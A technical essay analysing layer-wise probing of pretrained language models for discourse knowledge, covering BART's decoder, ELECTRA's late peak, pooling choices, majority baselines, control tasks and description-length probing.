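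The sentence ordering probe averaged the token vectors in every model, and ELECTRA still peaks late, at layer 10, while BERT peaks at layer 6, RoBERTa at 7 and GPT-2 at 8. ELECTRA's late peak is therefore not just a result of comparing averaged vectors with [CLS] vectors. ELECTRA also has the highest score on this task, with 0.43 against 0.41 for BART and 0.35 for BERT.

### BART's decoder and the segmentation task

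According to the abstract of the study, BART is the best model overall at capturing discourse, "but only in its encoder". The task scores don't support the second half of that statement very well:

| Task | Best encoder layer | Best decoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Sentence ordering | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Connective | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Nuclearity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relation | 0.62 | 0.62 |
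| EDU segmentation | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Story ending | 0.79 | 0.82 |

BART's encoder and decoder perform almost equally on six of the seven tasks. The decoder is slightly ahead on connectives and story endings, and the encoder is slightly ahead on next-sentence prediction and sentence ordering. The exception is segmentation, where the gap is very large.

Rescaling carries this one gap into the average. Here are the rescaled scores for the encoder layer and the decoder layer with the highest averages:

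| Task | Encoder layer 5 | Decoder layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sentence ordering | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Connective | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Nuclearity | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Relation | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EDU segmentation | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Story ending | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **0.80** |

The difference in segmentation is 0.55. Divided by seven, it lowers the decoder's average by about 0.08, which is more than the difference between the two layers' averages. Without segmentation, the best encoder layer, layer 6, averages about 0.86 and decoder layer 10 averages about 0.88, so the encoder no longer has an advantage. The decoder's lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much.

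BART's decoder does not do worse on relations and story endings, even though these require more understanding than finding clause boundaries does. This counts against Koto and colleagues' suggestion that the decoder focuses on generating text and is therefore less suited to understanding it. A narrower explanation would be that something about the decoder makes boundaries hard to decode from individual tokens.

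One possible explanation for BART's low segmentation score at layer 7 is the way the model is usually run. In training, the decoder receives the text shifted by one place, so its hidden state at each position is computed from the earlier tokens and the encoder's output, and is used to predict the token at that position. If the probing code kept this shift, the probe had to label each token from a state computed before the decoder received that token. The decoder could still recover the token with the help of the encoder, and more fully in higher layers, so the segmentation score should rise towards the top, as it does, from 0.10 at layer 7 to 0.47 at layer 12. This is speculation, since Koto and colleagues don't discuss the shift, but anyone with their code could check it.

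T5 fits their view better. Its encoder clearly beats its decoder on the next-sentence task (0.87 against 0.77) and on ordering (0.35 against 0.28), though the two are within 0.02 of each other on connectives, nuclearity and relations. Averaged over every task except segmentation, the best encoder layer scores 0.68 and the best decoder layer 0.57. T5's training may partly explain the gap. Its decoder learned mainly to write out the missing pieces of a text, while BART's learned to write out the whole text, so full sentences may be unusual input for T5's decoder.

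Even in BART, a high score in the decoder shows only that the relation can still be decoded there, not that the decoder computed it. Every decoder layer can draw on the encoder's final output, where relations and nuclearity are already as easy to decode as anywhere in the model, so the decoder may be copying this information.

### Why scores fall in the last layers

In BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2, relation scores fall by 0.04 to 0.06 between the best layer and the last. A common explanation is that the last layers specialize in the prediction the model was trained to make, so information that doesn't help with that prediction may become harder to decode.

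Comparing the seven models can't properly test the effect of the training objective because they differ in too many other ways. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, ran a much more controlled comparison. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, initial weights and data, and varied only the objective, which was next-word prediction, masked-word prediction or translation. They examined only the encoder of the translation model.

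They first measured how much each layer's hidden states reveal about the token at that position. They collected the hidden states of five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors at each layer. Then they estimated the mutual information between the token $x$ and the cluster $c$:

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

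This is high if the cluster nearly always identifies the token, and zero if the cluster gives no information about it.

The three training tasks produced different curves. In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one grew. In the masked-word model, information about the current token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues interpret this as two stages: the model first mixes in context to produce a more general vector, then reconstructs the identity of the token it has to predict. The translation encoder lost much less information about the current token than the next-word model did, and it had no second stage because it only supplies vectors to a decoder and makes no predictions itself.

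They also checked whether the nearest neighbours of a hidden state shared its CCG supertag, a detailed grammatical label for how a word combines with the words to its left and right. In the masked-word model, agreement on this label declined in the higher layers. In the next-word model, the part of the label that concerns the words to the left became more important, then less so as the model moved on to predicting the next word.

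None of this involves discourse, and a model with six layers and 512-dimensional hidden states is smaller than any 12-layer BERT. Still, the results fit several of the probing curves. GPT-2's average scores are highest in the middle layers and fall on every task by layer 12, as one would expect if the later layers replace information about the preceding text with a prediction of the next token. Between layers 11 and 12, RoBERTa's score falls from 0.59 to 0.56 on relations, from 0.53 to 0.48 on connectives and from 0.87 to 0.73 on segmentation, which would fit a last layer that restores individual words.

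The encoders of BART and T5 fit too, at least on relations. Like the translation encoder, they pass their output to a decoder, and their relation scores don't drop at the end. At encoder layer 6, T5's relation score is still rising, BART's is level, and both encoders reach their best ordering scores. Segmentation scores, however, fall from 0.82 to 0.62 over the last two layers of BART's encoder and from 0.33 to 0.28 in T5's, and the translation results give no obvious reason for this.

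This explanation applies less directly to BERT, because the relation probe takes as input the [CLS] vector, which BERT's training uses for next-sentence prediction, not to restore a word. BERT's relation score falls from 0.63 to 0.59 at layer 12, while its next-sentence score rises from 0.97 to 0.99. The last layer may well be specializing too, but in next-sentence prediction.

### ELECTRA's late peak

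If restoring words makes discourse harder to decode in the top layers, a model that never has to restore words should keep its scores into later layers. ELECTRA's main network only marks each token as original or replaced, and its average score falls by 0.05 from the best layer to the last, compared with 0.08 in BERT, 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in RoBERTa. Its score on connectives falls by only 0.01.

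Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found a similar difference on other tasks. They compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in a shuffled order. Each of their five tasks involves a single sentence: identifying grammatical dependencies, names, semantic roles, coreference, and the relation between two noun phrases, such as a thing and its destination.

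They also used a different kind of score. Imagine sending somebody the correct labels for $N$ examples when the other person already has the hidden states. With $K$ possible labels and no probe, this takes $N\log_2 K$ bits. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter. In the version that Fayyaz and colleagues used, the probe trains on growing portions of the data, and its errors on each new portion add to the length of the message. A property that is easy to learn from a few examples therefore gives a short message. Their score is the ratio between the two lengths:

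$$c = \frac{N\log_2 K}{\text{length of the message with the probe}}$$

A value of 1 means that the probe is no better than guessing.

ELECTRA had the highest value on all five tasks. On relations between noun phrases, its best layer reached 3.37, BERT's 3.04 and XLNet's 2.97, though on names ELECTRA and BERT were practically tied at 16.88 and 16.87. To summarize where each model concentrates the information, they calculated a centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by the scores:

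$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,c^{(l)}}{\sum_{l} c^{(l)}}$$

ELECTRA's centre of gravity was higher in the model than BERT's, and XLNet's was lower. Fayyaz and colleagues hypothesised a similar reason: recovering the input words is a surface task, so BERT and XLNet convert their vectors back into something closer to individual words, while ELECTRA's task of spotting replaced words requires more awareness of context. All three models lost some information towards the final layer, so replaced-token detection evidently reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

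The agreement between the two studies depends on the measure. If we apply the centre-of-gravity formula to the relation accuracies from Koto and colleagues, the result is 7.1 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA, which reverses the order of the two models. ELECTRA's early layers score 0.54 or more, which pulls its average down, while BERT's early [CLS] vectors score too low to affect its average much. ELECTRA's best layer is later than BERT's, but the information is also available earlier in ELECTRA.

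### The causal mask, sentence pairs and shared weights

GPT-2 differs from the other models in its causal mask as well as its training task. The mask hides later tokens, so the hidden states of the first clause contain nothing about the second. Koto and colleagues concluded that a pure decoder trained on next-word prediction is less effective at capturing discourse, and the mask may be the main reason.

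The relation tasks give little support for this. GPT-2's best scores are 0.60 on relations, 0.77 on nuclearity and 0.52 on connectives, compared with 0.61, 0.79 and 0.54 for RoBERTa, whose tokens can attend in both directions. These gaps are about as large as the differences between runs. The probe may compensate for GPT-2's causal mask, since it receives an average for each of the two spans and can combine them. GPT-2 is much further behind on story endings (0.77 against 0.86) and furthest behind on segmentation (0.42 against 0.92).

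The mask could plausibly matter a lot for segmentation. In the library passage, one boundary falls between "flooded" and "because". If the probe has to mark the last token before a boundary, it must detect the end of the clause from GPT-2's hidden state for "flooded", which is computed without access to the next word. If it has to mark the first token after the boundary, "because" is available and the mask is less of a handicap. BERT reaches only 0.56 even with access to both sides, so the mask can't be the only reason segmentation is difficult.

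BART's decoder has the same causal mask as GPT-2, but its tokens can access later text through the encoder, and it matches the encoder on relations and nuclearity. This suggests that the mask does little harm when the model can get the same information another way. It is weaker evidence about where GPT-2 peaks. Voita and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the training objective, because their next-word model combined the mask with next-word prediction.

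BERT and ALBERT, the only two models trained on pairs of segments, are also the only two whose next-sentence score is highest at layer 12, where both reach 0.99. Like RoBERTa's score, GPT-2's falls by the last layer, from 0.93 to 0.85, and ELECTRA's falls slightly, from 0.97 to 0.96. This pattern strengthens the case that BERT's layer-12 peak comes from its training. But BERT and ALBERT are also the only two models probed through [CLS], so part of the contrast could come from the choice of vector.

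Training on sentence order did not make ALBERT good at ordering sentences. Its ordering score falls from 0.33 at layer 2 to 0.13 at layer 12, the lowest of all 84 ordering scores. However, the ordering probe uses averaged token vectors rather than the [CLS] vector used in ALBERT's training. On the tasks that do use [CLS] vectors, ALBERT's scores barely change for several layers and then jump at the last layer, from 0.52 to 0.63 for relations and from 0.43 to 0.53 for connectives.

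All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so the model applies the same layer 12 times, each time to the previous output. This makes the jump at layer 12 rather puzzling. BERT's last layer can specialize because it has its own weights, but ALBERT's twelfth pass performs the same operation as its eleventh, so any difference between the two must come from their input vectors.

*ALBERT* (2019), which introduced the model, reports that the vectors oscillate instead of converging, although repeating one operation could in principle make them settle until further rounds hardly change them. The probing scores are consistent with this, since the relation score is almost flat from layer 6 to layer 10 but the ordering score keeps dropping. Training may have adjusted the shared layer to work best after exactly 12 rounds, because only the result of the twelfth round is used for the predictions.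 Koto and colleagues concluded that ALBERT's discourse knowledge is concentrated deep in the model. They did not test whether shared weights, sentence-order training or the [CLS] vector is responsible.

### Training data and model size

Models trained on more text don't reliably score better. BART and RoBERTa were both trained on 160 GB and do well. T5 was trained on 750 GB and has the lowest best average of the seven, while ELECTRA was trained on 16 GB and has the highest. Koto and colleagues called the results on this point mixed.

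Koto and colleagues list 16 GB of text for both ALBERT and BERT, but *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that ALBERT trained for longer and on more data. If that is right, the two models differ in more than sentence order and shared weights. The sizes in gigabytes also don't measure the number of passes over the text during training, which matters too.

Koto and colleagues tried to use models with about 110 million parameters, except for ALBERT, which has 12 million. Their main table lists T5 at 110 million, but their appendix lists the downloaded model as "t5-small", which doesn't seem to match. If the T5 they tested was smaller than the table states, its low scores are weaker evidence against its training objective or architecture.

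Even the pairs of models that look most useful for isolating one cause differ in more than one way. RoBERTa has BERT's design without next-sentence prediction, but it was trained on ten times as much text, and its probes use averaged vectors. ELECTRA and BERT were trained on the same amount of text, but their training tasks differ, and so does the pooling in their probes. Training the same architecture on the same text with each task in turn, as Voita and colleagues did, and then running the discourse probes on every layer would settle much more. For now, the training task remains the most convincing explanation for the results in the last layers, mainly because two independent studies support it.

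### A larger BERT, and BERT in other languages

BERT-large is a cleaner comparison because it was trained on the same tasks as BERT and differs mainly in having 24 layers and wider vectors. The nuclearity probe peaks two thirds of the way up both models, at layer 16 of 24 in BERT-large and layer 8 of 12 in BERT.

The scores also start to climb at a later layer in the large model. In BERT-base, the nuclearity score jumps from 0.65 to 0.75 between layers 4 and 5, and the relation score from 0.44 to 0.54. In BERT-large, the corresponding jumps come between layers 11 and 12, from 0.68 to 0.77 and from 0.47 to 0.57. If working out a relation took a fixed number of steps, BERT-large should also have managed it by layer 5. It seems to spread similar processing over more layers, so a statement such as "BERT encodes nuclearity at layer 8" is meaningful only if the total number of layers is also given.

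BART's encoder has only six layers, and its relation score peaks at the fifth and sixth. At layer 5 it scores 0.62, compared with 0.54 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa at the same layer. Relative depth doesn't always predict the best layer, since two thirds of the way up BART's encoder would be layer 4.

The extra layers raise the best score by at most 0.04 on every task except story endings, which gain 0.08.

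The best layers in the Chinese, German and Spanish BERT models are similar to the English ones:

| Language | Relation labels | Relation, best layers | Nuclearity, best layers | Segmentation, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 7–9 (0.65) | 8 (0.81) | 6–7 (0.56) |
| Chinese | 4 | 9–10 (0.68) | 7, 8, 10 (0.64) | 6–10 (0.83) |
| German | 31 | 8, 10 (0.35) | 8 (0.60) | 7 (0.76) |
| Spanish | 29 | 10 (0.56) | 10–11 (0.77) | 8 (0.69) |

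Relation scores peak between layers 7 and 10 in all four languages. They are a poor basis for comparing the languages, because the treebanks differ so much. The Chinese probe chooses among four relations and the German one among 31, and the German treebank has only 1,892 training pairs, against 16,903 for English. The German scores also vary more between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.07, so the best layer for German is less certain.

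Another study supports the idea that the low German score comes more from the treebank than from the language. *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2021) trained multilingual models on English relations and tested them on treebanks in six other languages, with all labels converted to the same 18 classes. The strongest model, XLM-RoBERTa large, got 72.9% right in English and 44.8% in German, its lowest result. Yet German was among the models' best languages for judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The German score was low even with shared labels, so the cause may be the German texts or how the annotators applied the relations.

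Kurfalı and Östling adjusted all the weights of each model, despite the word "probing" in their title, so their scores can't show which layer held the information. They did compare multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers, with a compressed six-layer version. The compressed model got 54.1% of the English RST relations right, compared with 66.7% for the full model. On implicit PDTB relations in English, the two were almost level, with F1 scores of 53.1 and 53.6. Half the layers were evidently enough for the four broad PDTB classes, though the compressed model also has fewer parameters and was trained to imitate the larger one.

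In the Chinese BERT, the nuclearity score is 0.53 at each of the first four layers. This equals the share of pairs in which both spans are nuclei, so the probe was probably giving the same answer for every pair. The score starts to rise at layer 5, where the English BERT's score jumps. The German BERT's score starts to rise at about layer 6, while the Spanish BERT's improves more gradually from the first layer.

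Koto and colleagues took the similar curves as a sign that their findings hold across languages and model sizes, but the curves show this only for BERT models. All five have the same basic design, and the relation and nuclearity probes use the [CLS] vector in each. RoBERTa's nuclearity score goes from 0.72 to 0.79 in small steps. The sudden rise around the middle in the BERT models may therefore reflect the point at which BERT's [CLS] vector starts to collect information from the rest of the input, whatever the language. Researchers would need to probe German or Chinese versions of ELECTRA and RoBERTa in the same way to find out whether the pattern is more general.

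## What a layer score depends on: pooling, baselines and the meaning of "best layer"

BERT's nuclearity score jumps between layers 4 and 5, but the jump may reflect the [CLS] vector more than BERT as a whole. Before scoring any layer, researchers choose how to pool its vectors, which of the vectors inside the layer to give the probe, what to compare the score with, and how to define the best layer. Any of these choices can change which layer counts as best, and scores can peak at one layer even when the probe has learned almost nothing.

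### One token or the average of many

The contrast is clearest in ALBERT, where Koto and colleagues used the [CLS] vector for five tasks and the token vectors for the other two.

| ALBERT task | Vector | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | [CLS] | 0.34 | 12 (0.99) | 0.99 |
| Connective | [CLS] | 0.29 | 12 (0.53) | 0.53 |
| Nuclearity | [CLS] | 0.63 | 12 (0.79) | 0.79 |
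| Relation | [CLS] | 0.40 | 12 (0.63) | 0.63 |
| Story ending | [CLS] | 0.56 | 12 (0.85) | 0.85 |
| Sentence ordering | Average | 0.29 | 2 (0.33) | 0.13 |
| EDU segmentation | Each token | 0.47 | 2 (0.54) | 0.11 |

ALBERT's scores on the five [CLS] tasks all peak at the last layer, while its scores on ordering and segmentation peak at layer 2 and then fall sharply. Whether its discourse information appears to be at the top of the model or near the bottom therefore depends on the choice of tasks.

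ALBERT's training may explain this. Sentence-order prediction uses the final [CLS] vector, so information about both segments has to reach it by layer 12, while the other tokens only have to help predict hidden words. But the tasks also differ, and ordering and segmentation peak fairly early in BERT too, at about layer 6, so pooling is probably not the whole explanation.

In their appendix, Koto and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector and reported that averaging generally does worse than [CLS] in the last layers of BERT. They show the results only as curves, without numerical values, and discuss them in one sentence. Still, the comparison means that BERT's good scores in the upper layers are partly due to using the [CLS] vector.

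On single sentences, by contrast, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found that averaging the token vectors generally worked better than using the first token's vector. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, they used both methods to train linear probes on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The probes had to detect two swapped words, an out-of-place noun or verb, or two joined clauses in the wrong order. On the clause-order task, the closest of the three to discourse, RoBERTa did much worse than BERT and ALBERT with the first token's vector but better than both with averages, so the ranking of the models depends on the pooling. Mosbach and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's poor results with the first token to its training, which has no task that involves the whole input. The same reasoning could explain why [CLS] does well on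 Koto and colleagues' pairs of texts, since BERT was trained to compare two segments using that vector.

Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical and then repeated the probes. In layers 7 to 12, accuracy at detecting swapped words rose by 4.73 points with the [CLS] vector, but by only 1.45 points with the average of the token vectors. Apparently, much of the information was already in the other tokens and fine-tuning moved it into [CLS]. Likewise, when [CLS] accuracy rises from one layer to the next, information may be moving in from other tokens, and the model may have computed it several layers earlier.

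Averaging can dilute information that only a few tokens encode. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found that averages matched or beat [CLS] in most layers of BERT. They also used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the probe's correct answers, and the contributions were very uneven. When two clauses had been swapped, for example, the conjunction between them could be one of the tokens that encoded the change. Each token has a weight of only $1/n$ in an average of $n$ tokens, so if "although" clearly encodes a concession but its span has 250 tokens, averaging may hide most of that signal. A probe on the connective's hidden state would be a useful comparison.

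The choice also affects how much the probe has to compute. The [CLS] vector represents both texts together, so the relation must already be encoded in it. Concatenating the two texts' averages gives the probe twice as many numbers and lets it compare the texts itself.

For the DiscoEval test suite, Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, ran each EDU through the model separately. BERT therefore never processed the two sides of a relation together, and only the probe, a linear classifier, compared them. Longer spans were represented by the average of their EDU vectors. The probe still got 58.8% of RST relations right with BERT's vectors, compared with 59.7% for Skip-thought, an older recurrent network that learned to predict neighbouring sentences.

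Koto and colleagues' best scores on a test set of the same size were 0.65 for BERT, 0.61 for RoBERTa and 0.60 for GPT-2. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used a different probe and averaged over all layers, and one of their printed labels combines the relation with nuclearity, which could make their task harder. But RoBERTa's score is barely higher than a classifier achieves when the model has processed each EDU in isolation, so much of the relation score probably comes from cues within each span.

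Chen and colleagues also tested BERT one layer at a time, using the [CLS] vector throughout. The best layer averaged 8.9 for the discourse tasks and 5.0 for SentEval, an older suite that mostly tests what a vector encodes about a single sentence. Pooling was the same for both suites, so it can't explain the gap, and the result is good evidence that discourse tasks benefit from deeper layers. However, the deeper layers must be adding something about each sentence that helps a classifier predict the relation, rather than the relation itself.

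### Majority baselines

Koto and colleagues published the label counts for their datasets but no majority baselines. The table below lists baselines calculated from those counts. The relation baseline is for the whole treebank because the counts don't separate training and test pairs.

| BERT task | Majority baseline | Layer 1 | Best score | Best score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English nuclearity | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
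| English relation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| English connective | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Chinese nuclearity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Chinese relation | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Chinese connective | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| German nuclearity | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| German relation | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| German connective | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Spanish nuclearity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
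| Spanish relation | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

At layer 1, BERT's accuracy on nuclearity is 0.62, while a probe that always put the nucleus first would score 0.59. Its accuracy on relations is only 0.01 above the baseline. The [CLS] vector evidently contains almost no useful information about either at this layer. By contrast, the five English models with averaged vectors score between 0.71 and 0.73 on nuclearity at layer 1.

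The German connective curve is worse. The most frequent label is "other", which groups all connectives too rare to have their own label and covers 69 of the 159 test pairs. Always predicting "other" therefore gives a baseline of 0.43, while scores at the 12 layers range from 0.38 to 0.45. The peak at layer 10 amounts to two or three more correct answers than the baseline. German relation scores also peak at layer 10 (jointly with layer 8), but this match means little because the connective curve shows almost nothing about depth.

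The Chinese curves do rise, though late. Connectives stay at their baseline through layer 5, one layer longer than nuclearity.

Baselines also change the comparison between languages. Chinese has the highest relation score and German by far the lowest. But Spanish gains the most over its baseline (0.33), followed by English (0.28) and German (0.24), while Chinese gains only 0.11. The German probe therefore learns more than its score of 0.35 suggests. The Chinese probe could be right more than half the time by always choosing the label for coordination.

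A more demanding baseline leaves out part of the input. In one DiscoEval task, Chen and colleagues took five consecutive sentences, moved one to the front and trained a classifier to predict where it belonged. With vectors from a recurrent network, the classifier was right 47.3% of the time with all five sentences and 43.2% with only the moved sentence, against 20% for guessing. Most of the gain over guessing therefore didn't depend on the other four sentences. It would be easy to run the same check for relations and nuclearity by training a probe on only one of the two spans at each layer and seeing how much of the curve remains.

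Small test sets add uncertainty that repeated runs don't capture. The variation between Koto and colleagues' three runs comes from the training, and doesn't include the luck of which examples ended up in the test set. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error from that source is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is about 0.04 for German connectives, 0.016 for English connectives and 0.01 for English relations. Because all the layers are tested on the same examples, their scores share some of this chance error, so the difference between two layers can be more reliable than either score. Even so, a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that one layer is the best.

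### Several best layers on one curve

These are BERT's nuclearity scores from layer 1 to layer 12:

0.62, 0.64, 0.62, 0.65, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79, 0.76

And these are GPT-2's:

0.72, 0.73, 0.73, 0.75, 0.75, 0.77, 0.76, 0.77, 0.76, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73

The answer to "where is nuclearity encoded?" depends on what we look for in these numbers:

| Definition | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
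| Highest score | 8 | 6 and 8 |
| Within 0.01 of the highest score | 7–10 | 6–9 |
| First layer with half of the rise since layer 1 | 5 | 4 |
| First layer with half of the rise above the majority baseline | 5 | 1 |
| Average layer, weighted by score | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The layer with the highest score is the natural choice for someone who wants to use the vectors for another task. The halfway point better shows when the information becomes available, and in BERT it comes three layers before the peak. The most accurate short answer is the range of layers within 0.01 of the highest score, since layers 7 to 10 are practically tied.

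GPT-2's score rises by only 0.05 after layer 1, while BERT's rises by 0.19. GPT-2's score peaks at layers 6 and 8, but most of what the probe can decode is already available at layer 1. Saying that both models "encode nuclearity at layer 8" would hide the most obvious difference between them, though some of that difference comes from pooling.

The weighted average is the centre of gravity that Fayyaz and colleagues used for ELECTRA. It hardly varies when applied to raw accuracies. A flat curve over 12 layers gives 6.5, as does GPT-2's curve, and BERT's gives only 6.8 despite its steep climb. Fayyaz and colleagues applied the formula to compression ratios, which can differ more between layers, but it is still worth checking how far a result is from the flat curve's value.

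### Learned layer weights and cumulative probes

A probe can also use all the layers at once and learn how much weight to give each. Tenney and colleagues did this for BERT in their study of the language-processing pipeline. For each token $i$, the probe receives a mixture of the hidden states from the starting vector (layer 0) to the last layer $L$:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s^{(l)} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

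The training procedure adjusts the numbers $a^{(0)}, \dots, a^{(L)}$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ along with the probe. The softmax makes the weights $s^{(l)}$ positive and makes them add up to 1. Their centre of gravity is then an average layer number:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\,s^{(l)}$$

The weights come entirely from the training data, while the expected layer comes from held-out data. The expected layer depends on how much adding each layer improves the score of a cumulative probe, which uses that layer and all the layers below it. Slobodkin and colleagues later used the expected layer to show the effect of context length.

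In the 24-layer BERT-large, the score improved most in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues argue that shallow cues are enough for many examples, so the score rises early, and that harder examples need later layers. They also noticed that the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. The weights are therefore a better guide to where the last hard examples become decodable than to where most examples do.

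Koto and colleagues didn't train cumulative probes, but their nuclearity scores allow a rough estimate of each model's expected layer. If a cumulative probe did exactly as well as the best single layer up to that point, and the majority baseline served as the score for layer 0, the expected layer would be about 4.6 for BERT and about 1.9 for GPT-2, although both models score highest at layer 8.

A high learned weight shows which layer the probe relied on, but the probe might have done nearly as well with other layers. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020) compared learned weights with a plain average of all layers on coreference, where a probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For BERT-large with averaged tokens, equal weights lowered the score only from 90.6 to 90.3. In XLNet, some of the learned weights were concentrated on a few layers, but equal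 weights lowered the score by an average of just 0.1 points.

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries and colleagues made a sensible compromise by training two probes at every layer, one on that layer alone and one on a mix of that layer and those below it. If only the single-layer probe's score dropped at a later layer, that would show that the layer had made the information harder to decode, although the mixed probe could still recover it from lower layers.

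Each of these summaries averages over examples that may behave differently. In a sentence from Tenney and colleagues' study, somebody "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes on BERT's lower layers label Toronto as a place. In higher layers, once the probes identify Toronto as the one beaten, the label changes to an organization, here a sports team. Discourse relations could vary in the same way. In the library passage, "because" might make the cause relation decodable within a few layers, while the elaboration between the two sentences becomes decodable only much later in the network. A best layer for "relations" would then fall between the two and describe neither very well.

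In their main DiscoEval results, Chen and colleagues gave all of BERT's layers equal weight, although the benchmark would have been a natural place to learn layer weights for discourse. Koto and colleagues probed single layers only.

### Control tasks

A good score may also reflect what the probe learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be an adverb, for instance. There is no linguistic pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

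$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely better on real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, didn't reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

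Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech. Accuracy alone would therefore favour a layer partly because it is closer to the words.

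Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that gets 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the study's other tests indicate the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Since the random tag depends on the word, a representation that preserves word identity makes the control task easier. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer as much as the probe, as with the two ELMo layers.

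The original method of assigning random labels to words doesn't work for discourse relations without changes. Words recur, but the same pair of clauses almost never does, so the probe can't memorize a pair's label and reuse it on the test set. The random labels would have to depend on something that recurs, such as the first word of the second span. If a probe could learn those labels easily, it could also predict many real relations from a few common opening words.

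*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning can be patched in successfully. A state's position in the chain is a strong cue. One control gives all the states at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes on the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Researchers could do the same for discourse by shuffling relation labels among pairs that share a connective. If probes still did better on the real labels, the advantage would have to come from something other than the connective.

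### Description length

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Description length, which Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare BERT and ELECTRA, takes this into account. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced it to probing. The version described earlier, in which the probe trains on growing portions of the data, is their online code. If the labels come in blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the length of the message in bits is

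$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Each of the $|B_1|$ labels in the first block takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode, because no probe has been trained yet. For each later block $s$, $q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $s-1$ blocks assigns to the correct label $y_j$ given the hidden state $x_j$. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total.

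Their variational code charges for the probe directly. It treats the probe's weights $w$ as uncertain, with a distribution $\beta$ after training and $\alpha$ before it:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\Big]$$

Here $q_w$ is the probability from a probe with weights $w$. The first term measures how far training moved the distribution, and it is the code length of the probe. The second term is the code length of the labels given the probe. A complicated probe can still give a shorter total code, but only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than the length of its own description.

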